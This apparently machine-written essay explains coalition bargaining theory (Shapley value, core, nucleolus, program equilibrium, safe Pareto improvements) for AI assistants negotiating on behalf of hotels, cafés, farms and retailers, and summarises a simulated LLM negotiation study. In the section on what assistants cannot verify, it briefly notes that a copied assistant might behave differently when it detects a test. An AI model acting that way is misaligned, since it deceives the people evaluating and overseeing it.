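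In the buying group, if café C gets x, its own surplus is x and the surplus of the other two is (100 − x) − 60 = 40 − x. The smaller of these surpluses is largest when x = 20. The same calculation gives B 20, so the hotel gets the remaining 60, and the nucleolus is (60, 20, 20).

| Division | Hotel A | Café B | Café C | Smallest surplus of any coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal thirds | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 6.7 |
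| Shapley value | 46.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Nucleolus | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

All three divisions are in the core. The Shapley value bases each party's share on its average contribution to coalitions, both small and large. The nucleolus gives more to parties in coalitions that could easily leave. It puts the worst-off groups first, rather than the worst-off individual parties, and here the groups closest to leaving are the two pairs that include the hotel. Giving those pairs more means giving the hotel more, so the cafés get less under this rule than under either of the others.

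The cafés could also negotiate as one party. Their joint fallback would then be $20 and the hotel's $0, so an equal split of the remaining $80 would give the hotel $40 and each café $30. The hotel couldn't easily break up this alliance. To tempt B away, it would have to offer B more than $30 of the $60 they could save together, leaving itself less than $30.

The core and the Shapley value can also conflict. In the case where the hotel and café B save $90 without C, the Shapley value is about (51.7, 31.7, 16.7), so A and B receive 83.3 together but could get 90 by leaving. To keep them, C has to accept 10 or less, and the nucleolus gives it 5. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) gives a simple test for three parties. If the game is rescaled so that each party alone gets 0, all three together get 1, and the pairs get a ≤ b ≤ c, the Shapley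 value is in the core exactly when c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/4. The original buying group passes, since 0.6 is less than 0.8, but the version with $90 fails.

They also calculated how often this happens across all three-party games in which the core isn't empty and merging coalitions never loses anything, treating every combination of a, b and c as equally likely. The Shapley value is in the core in 64% of these games. Real negotiations aren't spread evenly across those combinations, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a contribution-based rule would hold among actual buyers. Still, parties who adopt the rule can't assume that nobody will want to leave.

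### Being small and being replaceable

Serrano applies the Shapley value to a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. If one party has 90 seats and five have two each, the large party gets all the power, because the others' votes never matter. If two parties have 48 seats each and four have one each, every one-seat party gets 10% of the power, because the large parties compete for its vote. If two parties have 46 seats each, one has five and three have one each, the three largest parties get a third of the power each and the one-seat parties get none. A buying group that weights votes by turnover could produce any of these patterns, so a small member should check which majorities need its vote before it worries about its percentage of the votes.

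A party can lose more from having a substitute than from being small. In Shapley's glove market, each trader owns one left glove or one right glove. A pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. With one owner of each kind, each gets 50 cents. If a second right-glove owner joins, the Shapley value gives the left-glove owner about 67 cents and each right-glove owner about 17. The core gives the left-glove owner the whole dollar, because if one right-glove owner asked for even a cent, the other could undercut them.

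Even when the imbalance is as slight as eight right gloves to seven left ones, the core gives the right-glove owners nothing, while the Shapley value gives them about 34 cents each. Shapley defends the higher figure on the grounds that two right-glove owners could withdraw from the market and make left gloves more plentiful, but that requires the right-glove owners to act together. Serrano reviews theorems showing that in very large markets the core shrinks towards the outcomes that competitive prices would produce, which leaves a single trader almost nothing to bargain over.

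### When every division can be overturned

Now suppose that any two of the three parties can take the whole $100 without the third, as in a majority vote over a fixed sum. Equal thirds would give each party $33.33, but A and B can agree on $50 each and leave C out. C can then offer A $60 and keep $40, and B can respond by offering C $50. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by making its own agreement, so the core is empty.

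The arithmetic is short. Each of the three pairs would have to receive at least 100, which makes 300 in total. But adding up the pairs counts every party twice, so the total is only 200. For three parties that can't lose by joining together, the core is non-empty exactly when

v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2 × v(ABC)

The buying group satisfies this condition, with 140 against 200. Olga Bondareva published the general condition in 1963, and Shapley reached it independently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967). Serrano explains the condition as time-sharing. If each party spent half its time in each of its two possible pairs, the pairs would produce half of 300, or 150, which is more than the full group's 100.

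The Shapley value and the nucleolus still give equal thirds here, since the parties are identical. Both rules produce a division even when no party has a reason to keep to it. An assistant could defend equal thirds as fair, but it couldn't tell its principal that the other two would honour the split. A more capable assistant wouldn't help, because its rivals could always find two parties who would do better under a different deal.

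### Protections and what they cost

Exclusion is less of a threat when returns grow with size. A game is convex if each party adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. The buying group isn't convex, because a café adds $60 to the hotel alone but only $40 once the other café has joined. If the supplier cut the discount for the hotel and one café from $60 to $40, a café would add $40 to the hotel alone and $60 to the hotel and the other café. All six joining orders would then give divisions in the core, and their average would be the Shapley value, (40, 30, 30).

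Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved in general that the value of a convex game is the centre of gravity of the core's corner points. His later article, *Cores of convex games* (1971), adds that this core is large. A party asking for its average contribution can therefore answer a threat to leave by showing that those who leave wouldn't gain. But the parties seldom choose the returns themselves, which in this case depend on the supplier's price list. The change also means that if C goes out of business for some other reason, the hotel and café B will save $40 instead of $60. A large core also allows many lopsided divisions, still including (80, 20, 0).

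Parties can adopt a unanimity requirement themselves. If no agreement takes effect until all three sign, the amount each pair can get on its own falls to 0. The majority game then has a core again, and no pair can cut out the third party.

However, a veto creates hold-up power. Without the unanimity requirement, café C could never insist on more than $40, because the others would go ahead without it. A veto lets C refuse to sign until it gets more, and if the talks collapse, everyone gets $0. The hotel also gains a veto, and the cafés lose the option of falling back on the $20 they save together, which had capped the hotel's share at $80. The core under unanimity therefore includes (100, 0, 0), where the hotel takes the whole gain. As in two-party bargaining, the party that can best withstand delay, often the hotel, is likely to use its veto most effectively.

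Unanimous agreement gets harder as the group grows. If each of 20 members independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, all 20 accept only about 36% of the time. Giving only one member a veto is worse for the rest. If any majority that includes A can take the $100, but B and C can't take it without A, the game is the same as the glove market with one left glove, and A gets the full $100 in the core.

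Rules on admission and exit are more flexible. In the majority game, the group could require any pair that leaves to pay $33.33 to the party left behind. The pair would keep $66.67, the same as under equal thirds, so it wouldn't gain by leaving, and no money would be lost. But something outside the group has to enforce the payment, and a fee on every departure would trap a small member that had found a better supplier. Charging the fee only when leavers shut someone out avoids this, provided someone can decide which departures count.

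Open admission protects newcomers at the expense of the members they resemble. When the second right-glove owner joined the glove market, the first one's Shapley value fell from 50 cents to 17. Closed admission would have protected the first owner but left the second with a glove it couldn't sell. Small parties therefore don't have a common interest in admission rules, and one that argues for openness before it joins may have good reason to oppose it afterward.

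### Proposals, votes and who speaks first

The core describes which divisions would survive, but not how a group reaches one. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, survey models that set this out step by step:

1. A procedure selects a party to make a proposal.
2. The proposer names a coalition and a division of what that coalition can obtain.
3. The other members of the proposed coalition accept or reject in turn.
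4. If all of them accept, the coalition forms, and any remaining parties continue without it.
5. If one rejects, time passes, the gain loses some of its value, and the procedure selects a proposer again.

A majority vote fits the same scheme, because a proposal to any majority of the members can pass without the others. The outcome depends heavily on who makes the next proposal. In some models, the proposer is chosen at random with equal odds for everyone. In others, the party that rejected the last offer makes the next one. The amounts below are for three parties dividing $100, when each round of delay reduces the value by 10% and each party always makes the same offers in the same situation.

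| Who must agree | Next proposer | Proposer | Second party | Third party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any two | Random | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Any two | Whoever rejected | 52.6 | 47.4 | 0 |
| All three | Random | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| All three | Whoever rejected | 35.7 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

In the first row, each party expects a third of the money before anyone knows who will propose. A party that rejects an offer can therefore expect $33.33 a round later, which is worth $30 now, so it accepts $30. The proposer needs only one partner, so it pays one party $30 and keeps the rest. Under unanimity, it has to pay both other parties $30.

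The right to make the next offer helps a responder considerably, but not a party that nobody approaches. Requiring unanimity means every party must be included, but the division still depends on who makes the proposals. When all three must agree and chance picks the proposer, each party's expected share equals its probability of being picked. If the hotel's assistant proposes half the time and each café's assistant a quarter of the time, they can expect $50, $25 and $25. If the hotel's assistant makes every proposal, the cafés gain nothing from their vetoes, because rejecting one offer only leads to another from the hotel. A platform may therefore determine the division by letting its largest member draft the agreement.

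Step-by-step formation can also waste part of the gain. Take the version in which the hotel (A) and café B save $90 without C, with a random proposer and the same 10% cost of delay. Including C adds only $10. If A and B always included C, it would expect a third of the $100 next time and would hold out for $30 now, so they'd be better off without it. If they never included C, it would accept about $7, so they'd be better off including it. In equilibrium, A and B each leave C out of nearly half their proposals. C therefore ends with nothing in about 32% of negotiations, and each time the group loses $10 it could have shared.

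Nobody in this example has hidden information, and nothing stops the three from signing together. Ray and Vohra point out that this kind of inefficiency can't arise with only two parties. Here, the inefficiency depends on the agreement between A and B being final. If they could reopen it, all three would gain from bringing C in later, although C would then be bargaining with a united pair over $10. According to Ray and Vohra, the right to renegotiate can restore efficiency where coalitions don't affect outsiders, but not in general. In the models where existing members must consent to any change, a small member that has already signed is also protected from a pair that wants to drop it, but it can still be left out of the first agreement.

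A group could instead choose a procedure because of the division it produces. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell designed one in 1996 that leads to the Shapley value. A proposer is picked at random, and everyone must agree to the proposal. If someone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing while the others carry on. In the simplest version, the proposer always leaves. If the hotel's proposal failed, the cafés would have $20 to divide and would expect $10 each, so the hotel offers them $10 each and keeps $80. If a café's proposal failed, the hotel and the other café would expect $30 each, so the café offers them $30 each and keeps $40. Averaged over the three possible proposers, the hotel gets (80 + 30 + 30)/3 = 46.7 and each café gets (40 + 10 + 30)/3 = 26.7.

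Ray and Vohra object that such procedures aren't designed to resemble any observed bargaining. The objection matters less for software, since a platform could impose the procedure on the assistants that use it. The procedure would still need parties who trust the expulsion rule and assistants that can work out the value of rejecting an offer. A café whose assistant accepted the hotel's first demand out of caution would lose the rule's protection.

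### Outsiders

The characteristic function v gives each coalition one number, regardless of what everyone else does. One number isn't enough when coalitions affect one another. If the hotel and café B place a large order and the supplier then has less oil to sell, café C may pay $10 more than it did before anyone cooperated. v(C) would then need to be 0 when all three act separately and −10 when the other two combine.

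A coalition's payoff can depend on how the other parties group themselves. Theorists represent this with a partition function, which records the payoff under each possible grouping. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, used it to build a bargaining model for cases where agreements are binding and such effects are widespread. As with threats between two parties, whether a deal leaves someone worse off depends on the fallback used for comparison. For example, once A and B have combined, C would accept a joint agreement that left it at −5, although it had 0 before they combined.

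Outsiders can also benefit from an agreement, which gives parties a reason not to join. Ray and Vohra use the example of firms considering a cartel. In a textbook model of three identical firms that each decide how much to sell, with profits scaled to whole numbers, each firm earns 9 when all compete and 12 when all three combine. If only two combine, they restrict their sales and earn 8 each, while the third earns 16 from the higher price. But if one firm left the three-firm cartel to earn that 16, the remaining two would do better competing, for 9 each rather than 8, and the firm that left would also earn 9 instead of 12. An assistant advising a firm on whether to leave therefore has to predict how the others will regroup, which it can't work out from a list of v(S). These figures also leave out the customers who pay the higher price, whom the law on price-fixing largely exists to protect.

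### Calculating a fair share in a large group

Three parties can form seven coalitions, twenty can form 1,048,575, and thirty can form more than a billion. Calculating the Shapley value requires the value of every coalition, and in general so does calculating the nucleolus or checking that a division is in the core.

Regular structure can greatly reduce the work. Shapley gives the example of a landlord and identical peasants, where the crop depends only on how many people work the land. If f(k) is the crop that k workers produce, the landlord's value with n − 1 peasants is the average of f(0), f(1) and so on up to f(n − 1). With 30 parties, the calculation needs crop values for only 30 coalition sizes instead of about a billion separate coalitions.

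When the members all differ, an assistant can estimate the Shapley value by drawing joining orders at random and averaging each party's contributions. If a party's contribution always lies between $0 and $100, then 10,000 random orders give an estimate with a standard error of at most 50 cents. Sampling works less well for the core, because a single coalition with a reason to leave can break an agreement, and the sample may miss that coalition.

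Estimating what each coalition could save is often harder than calculating the shares. Most coalitions never form, so someone has to estimate, for example, what the hotel and café C would have saved without café B, and every party has a financial interest in the answer. Under the Shapley value, raising the estimate of what the hotel and either café could save as a pair from $60 to $75 would move $5 from the two cafés to the hotel. The hotel probably buys more oil and has better records of what suppliers charge, so the cafés may have to dispute the estimate using the hotel's own data.

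## Theory: what could make assistants keep an agreement

The rules for dividing a gain assume that the parties will keep their agreement, but one of them can often do better by breaking it. Suppose the supermarket chain and the farm trade every month, and each earns 30 a month by keeping their agreement. Either could get 50 once by breaking it. The chain could take a delivery and refuse to pay the full price, or the farm could sell its best produce elsewhere. The other side would then stop trading, and the cheater would get only its fallback of 10 a month.

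Let δ be the weight a party puts on the next month compared with this one, the same number that measures patience in Rubinstein's model. Keeping the agreement is worth 30 + 30δ + 30δ² and so on, which adds up to 30/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 50 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (50 − 30)/(50 − 10) = 0.5

With a fallback of 20, the same calculation gives 20/30, or about 0.67. A party with a better fallback is harder to hold to an agreement because it loses less when the relationship ends. A chain that can turn to other suppliers may therefore break an agreement that the farm would keep.

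The division also affects whether an agreement lasts. Suppose the chain's fallback is 20, the farm's is 10, and they share 60 a month. Either can still get 50 by cheating, and both have a weight of 0.6. The chain then keeps the agreement only if it gets at least 32, and the farm only if it gets at least 26. An even split fails because the chain would get only 30 and break the agreement. Nash's rule gives the chain 35 and the farm 25, so the farm would break it. The agreement lasts only if the chain gets between 32 and 34 and the farm gets the rest, which means the farm has to accept less than half.

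The weight also depends on how likely the parties are to trade again. A party that values next month's money at 95% of this month's, but sees only a 60% chance of trading again, has a weight of 0.57. If a cheat can collect 50 for two months before the other side notices, the weight needed in the first example rises from 0.5 to 0.71. An assistant that can come back under a new name may escape punishment altogether.

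Punishing a cheat also loses money for the party that does it. If the chain cheats, the farm would then get 10 a month by refusing to trade and 30 by trading again. If the chain expects the farm to give in, the threat won't deter it. A short stoppage is easier for the farm to carry out, but a chain with a fallback of 20 would lose only 10 a month. Over two months, that equals the 20 it gained by cheating, so a two-month stoppage won't deter a chain that values later money less than money now. A three-month stoppage works only if the chain's weight on later money is at least 0.81.

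### Deposits, escrow and automatic contracts

In a one-off sale, a party that cheats loses no future gains from the agreement, so something outside the relationship has to change the payoffs. In this example, cheating gains a party 20 immediately. If cheating also forfeits a deposit of more than 20, the party does better to keep the agreement.

Whoever holds the deposits has to work out who, if anyone, broke the agreement. Suppose the holder catches 80% of breaches but wrongly blames an honest party in 5% of deals. Cheating then raises the chance of losing the deposit by 75 percentage points, so the deposit has to be about 26.7 to deter it, and an honest party loses 1.33 per deal on average. Equal deposits also burden the farm more than the chain, because the farm may have to borrow the money, while the chain can probably leave it idle.

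An escrow agent is a neutral third party that takes the chain's money before the farm delivers and pays the farm once the produce arrives. Neither side can then end up with both the money and the goods. The agent has to observe the delivery and often its quality. If it pays only when the chain confirms that the delivery is acceptable, the chain can delay its confirmation and demand a discount. The farm cares most about the payment date, so it may well agree. A small supplier is safer if the agent pays after three days unless the chain shows that something is wrong with the delivery.

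Automatically executed contracts replace the agent's judgment with code. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, and it transfers money when its conditions are met. It can check a payment, a deadline or a digital signature on that record, but someone has to report whether lettuce is fresh, and the contract will act on that report even if it is false. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that decentralised cryptographic commitments bring their own security and integrity risks.

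Reliable enforcement can also harm outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes sellers that promise to match any competitor's price. A seller that cuts its price wins no customers from its rivals, because they match the cut. In the standard model, charging the monopoly price becomes every seller's best choice whatever the others do, so customers pay more than they would under competition.

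### Programs that read each other

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that smart contracts can read each other's code, so one contract's promise can depend on another's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) developed the theory before blockchains existed, building on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

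Suppose the chain and the farm meet only once. If both keep the agreement, each gets 30. If only one breaks it, that party gets 50 and the other gets 0. If both break it, each gets 10. Each party gets more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, so both break it and end with 10, although both would prefer 30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that each party gives a program to a shared computer instead of choosing directly. Both could submit the following program:

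*If the other program is identical to this one, keep the agreement. Otherwise, break it.*

Both then keep the agreement and get 30. If the farm submits any other program, the chain's program breaks the agreement and the farm gets at most 10. The same is true for the chain, so neither gains by switching programs. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

He extended the result to any number of players. Their programs specify an outcome, and if one player submits a different program, all the others do whatever hurts that player most. Any feasible outcome can be a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least its threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when it responds as well as it can.

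For a smaller party, the threat point may be far below its fallback. If the chain can cut the farm's fallback from 40 to 0 by spreading damaging stories, as in the earlier example, Tennenholtz's theorem allows outcomes that give the farm anything from 0 upwards. Programs that make promises credible can also make threats credible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* also raises the concern that transparency might make aggressive commitments more attractive.

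Being able to read each other's code doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains that any equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium if the players submit programs that ignore the other's code. So two programs that always break the agreement are also in equilibrium, and each party gets 10.

Exact matching is also fragile. One extra space in one program would make both break the agreement, and assistants from different companies would almost never match. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses a more tolerant design. With a small probability ε, the program keeps the agreement without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. The other program may simulate it in turn, but if ε is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after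 20 steps on average. Two programs of this kind always keep the agreement with each other.

A program that always breaks the agreement would get 50 with probability ε and 10 otherwise, which averages less than 30 as long as ε is below one half. If the lower payoff were 20 instead of 10, ε would have to be below one third. These are the same limits as in the monthly trade, with 1 − ε in place of δ. They match because games between such programs correspond to repeated games, as Caspar Oesterheld proved in 2019.

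The design doesn't extend easily to three parties, so the hotel and the two cafés would need a different program. If each program simulates the other two, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average when ε is 5%, so the simulations tend to multiply instead of dying out.

### What assistants can't yet verify

Today's assistants have no reliable way to check each other's instructions. A company's assistant usually runs on the company's servers or its provider's, and the other side sees only the messages. The assistant can promise to keep an agreement if the other side does, or even display its instructions, but the other side can't verify the promise or tell whether those instructions are the ones in use.

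Even genuine instructions would not be enough to show that an assistant will keep an agreement. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests treating the prompts people write as programs that language models interpret. But a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and nobody can yet prove from its prompt and internal parameters what it will do in every situation. Running a copy of the other side's assistant would provide some evidence, but the owner would have to hand over the copy, and it might behave differently when it detects a test.

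Openness can also hurt the weaker bargainer, because an assistant's instructions may contain its principal's spending limit, deadline and fallback. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* also cites work showing that the ability to simulate another agent can reduce welfare by making new threats possible.

### Mediators

A mediator that acts for the parties can avoid most of this. In the one-off game, it could announce that it will keep the agreement for both parties if both delegate to it, but will break the agreement on behalf of a party that delegates alone.

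If the farm delegates, the chain gets 30 if it also delegates and at most 10 if it doesn't. If the chain doesn't delegate and breaks the agreement, the farm gets 10 whether it delegates or breaks the agreement itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than breaking the agreement, and it is better when the other party delegates too.

The mediator needs to know only who has delegated to it, and it needs no power over anyone who hasn't. But both principals must trust it to follow the announced rule, and it must be able to carry out what it promises for each of them, which can include placing orders and transferring money but not harvesting the farm's vegetables.

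It also chooses the division. If it announced 45 for the chain and 15 for the farm, both would still do better by delegating than by ending up with 10. A platform that earns most of its fees from supermarket chains would have a reason to choose such a division.

### When two fair assistants disagree

These mechanisms can help only after the parties have reached an agreement. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies assistants that are willing to cooperate but follow different principles of fairness. In one of the paper's games, both players gain only if they make the same choice. They get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, and 2 each if both choose the second. If their choices differ, both get 0.

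An assistant that maximises the sum of the gains chooses the first option, which totals 5 rather than 4. One that maximises the smaller gain chooses the second. One that follows Nash's rule prefers to toss a coin that both can see, because the average gains are then 3 and 1.5, and their product is 4.5 instead of 4. Each rule is defensible, but if one player's assistant maximises the sum and the other's maximises the smaller gain, they choose different options and both principals get nothing.

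The problem is easier when the players' positions are interchangeable. If the two options give (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial rule supports a fair coin toss. If the options give (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial rule supports a demand for the second. Reasonable rules conflict in cases between these two, and most deals between a large firm and a small one are probably such cases.

Stastny and colleagues trained simple software agents separately on four small games and then paired them. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated with partners they hadn't trained with. In the games with several ways, they did slightly worse when both pursued the same kind of fairness and much worse when they didn't. Punishment sustains agreements in repeated trade, but it can also destroy them when agents follow different fair rules. In one of these games, where players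 collected coins on a grid, an agent following one fair rule treated some of its partner's attempts to follow another as cheating and punished them.

The researchers then gave some agents a set of acceptable rules. If its partner seemed to be following a different fair rule, the agent picked again from its set. It punished only what it still regarded as cheating. In the first game, coordination now failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

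But an agent that accepts two rules will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. A principal with a poor fallback has the most to lose if talks fail, so it is likely to tell its assistant to be flexible and get a worse deal as a result.

These agents were far simpler than current assistants, and they knew each other's payoffs exactly. Assistants based on language models can discuss which rule to use, which could help, but each side would have a reason to argue for the rule that favours it.

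### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) found in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that principals can sometimes gain from an agreement even if they agree neither on what is fair nor on what would happen without it. In their setting, each principal trusts its representative to bargain well, but no principal can predict how the bargaining will end. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves no principal worse off than under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played.

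In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can send its military or only its leader. In the table, Aliceland chooses the row and its payoff comes first.

| | Demand, military | Refrain, military | Demand, leader | Refrain, leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Demand, military** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
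| **Refrain, military** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better by raising a military, whatever the other does, so both raise one. That leaves the four outcomes at the top left. If both also demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each.

The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and, by default, tell them to do their best. They could instead tell both commissions to send only a leader, and to treat a clash between two demanding leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions would then face the four outcomes at the bottom right, but with −3 in place of 1 when both demand. For them, this is the same game as before with the choices renamed.

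If the commissions would have gone to war, both leaders now demand the desert instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3. If Aliceland would have won the desert because Bobbesia backed down, it still does, with payoffs of 2 for Aliceland and 0 for Bobbesia. The other two outcomes don't change either.

The parliaments can accept this without agreeing on how likely war is. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country expects a payoff of 0.75. The new instructions raise this to 1. A parliament certain that its own side would win expects 2 either way.

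The fictional −3 is essential. If the commissions knew that a clash between leaders would do no harm, both would always demand, and each country would always get 1. A parliament that expected to win 2 would reject that arrangement.

Farms and supermarkets could try something similar. Suppose a crop spoils whenever both assistants hold out for their own price. The farm and the supermarket could agree that, if their assistants deadlock, the crop will be sold at a preset price that both prefer to letting it spoil. They would still instruct their assistants to bargain as if the crop would spoil.

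Each country's instruction must depend on the other's. If Bobbesia alone left its military at home, Aliceland could send its own and get 5, while Bobbesia would get −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that matching conditional instructions can form a program equilibrium, so their proposal relies on the kind of verification that present assistants lack.

In some games, both owners can gain even if only one assistant is verifiable. In another example, one robot has an incentive to steal a shared resource, and a second robot guards it so closely that neither works well. The owners get payoffs of 1 and 2, respectively. If the first owner credibly forbids its robot to steal, the second robot opens access and both owners get 4.

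### Objections and later replies

The argument assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose an action if another is better whatever the other side does, and removing the worse action doesn't change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the choices have different names.

People don't always satisfy the second assumption, because they may settle on whichever outcome stands out in context. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should be part of the description of the game. This makes the assumption more precise but doesn't show that real assistants satisfy it. Wording can affect what a language model does. An assistant that would avoid a war may be bolder when told that only leaders will meet, or it may work out that the −3 is fictional. Principals would need to test their assistants before relying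 on the guarantee.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the first assumption can fail if the representatives make their own commitments or play the game repeatedly. Monthly trade makes promises easier to keep, but it may also weaken the case for a safe improvement.

A party may also refuse an improvement because the danger of a clash helps it win concessions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this with an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Each principal expects the other side to yield, so each sends an assistant that insists on that principal's favourite slot, and the meeting never happens.

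The proposed remedy adds a renegotiation step:

1. Each program works out what the two original programs would do.
2. If the result is wasteful, each program names an outcome that is better for at least one party and worse for neither.
3. If both name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they do what they would have done originally.

A party can still bargain as hard as before, because the extra step takes effect only when both programs agree. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that some program with this step is always at least as good for a party as one without it, if the party is sure others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

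The parties still have to choose among improvements. In a variant of the desert game, one improvement could give Aliceland the desert peacefully whenever both sides demand it, while another could divide the benefits more evenly. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could accept whichever safe improvement the other side wants, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. This is often better than risking war, but it lets the other side choose how to divide the gain.

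DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program, and a shared rule picks one from the overlap. Under further assumptions about what the parties believe, each party can secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. For the two people scheduling a meeting, this minimum is 1 each, so they do at least as well as in the third slot.

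The guarantee helps the farm much less. In the two-issue negotiation, the efficient outcomes run from (0, 30) to (100, 0), so each party's lowest efficient payoff is 0, which is no better than having no deal. The guarantee protects a smaller party only when every efficient outcome gives that party something, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their method can't provide a stronger guarantee in general.

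They also assume that each party can read the other's code precisely and check that it follows a template. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe improvements through commitments that others can verify afterwards. Such commitments may suit assistants better. An auditor could inspect an assistant's instructions and records after the deal, and the assistant's principal could lose a deposit if they didn't match what the principal had promised.

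Side payments make safe improvements possible in more situations. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but it never does because swerving is always better for it.

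The representatives first play with tokens, and the principals commit to actions and payments that depend on the result. If the first player's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second player concedes and the first pays it 3, so their payoffs are 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar arrangements can raise the payoffs from a double dare from −9 to −2 each, and those from a double swerve from 3 to 4 each. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the representatives have the same incentives as before.

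Sauerberg and Oesterheld then generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the gains were larger. The payoffs were random, though, so these results are weak evidence of how often real negotiations would offer such gains. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to choose among the available improvements.

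A safe improvement can also give the whole gain to one party. In another version of Chicken, neither player can concede, and the first player gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while the second swerves. The best safe improvement of this type raises the first player's payoff from −9 to −6 when both dare, from 1 to 2 when only the second dares, and from 3 to 3.6 when both swerve. The second player, who had less to win, gets the same payoff as before in every outcome.

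If each player's prize for daring is 5, side payments alone can't produce a safe improvement, but an outside investor can help. The players commit to an outcome with a total payoff of 6, regardless of their tokens. They then sell the investor a claim to the difference between 6 and the total their tokens would have produced. This claim is worth 24 if both tokens are "dare" and 0 otherwise.

An investor who expects each player to dare one time in six would pay up to 2/3 for the claim, which gives each player 1/3 in advance. An escrow agent keeps the money and hides the price until the game is over, so that the price doesn't affect the players' choices. If both dare, each still loses 9, less the 1/3 it received, and a household with little money might be unable to pay.

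A safe improvement must leave no player worse off than they would have been by default, which rules out some good compromises. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which the players could agree on 3 each. If by default one of them wins 4 and the other gets 0, with equal chances of either result, each player expects 2 and would gain on average from the agreement. But no safe improvement can guarantee 3 each, because whoever would have won 4 would lose 1. If the chain's assistant usually wins, a safe improvement can spare the farm the losses from failed talks, but it can't require the chain to give up any of its winnings.

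## Simulated negotiations between two assistants

Researchers simulate negotiations to find out which of the theoretically possible deals two assistants reach. They give two language models private instructions, let them exchange messages until they agree or give up, and calculate what each imaginary principal would have received.

### What a weaker assistant costs

*The Automated but Risky Game* covers consumer purchases. The researchers collected the retail prices of 100 real cars, electronic devices and homes, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate what each one cost the seller. The seller's assistant knew both figures. The buyer's assistant knew the retail price and had a budget, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. Each of nine models negotiated as both buyer and seller with every model, including itself, with 50 products and five budgets per pairing.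 If the two assistants hadn't agreed after 30 rounds, there was no deal.

To measure the disadvantage of having a weaker assistant, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. They compared sales where it acted for both sides with sales where one side had GPT-3.5 or a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 instead. They included only the 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

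| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Discount from retail price | Average price compared with two strong models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | about 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | about 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | about 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | about 8% lower |
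| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | about 7% lower |

The percentages given for the sellers' losses are drops in the sale price, though the researchers describe them as lost profit. The seller's costs stay the same, so its profit falls by a larger proportion. If a product costs the seller $70 and two strong assistants would agree on $100, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $30 to $16.

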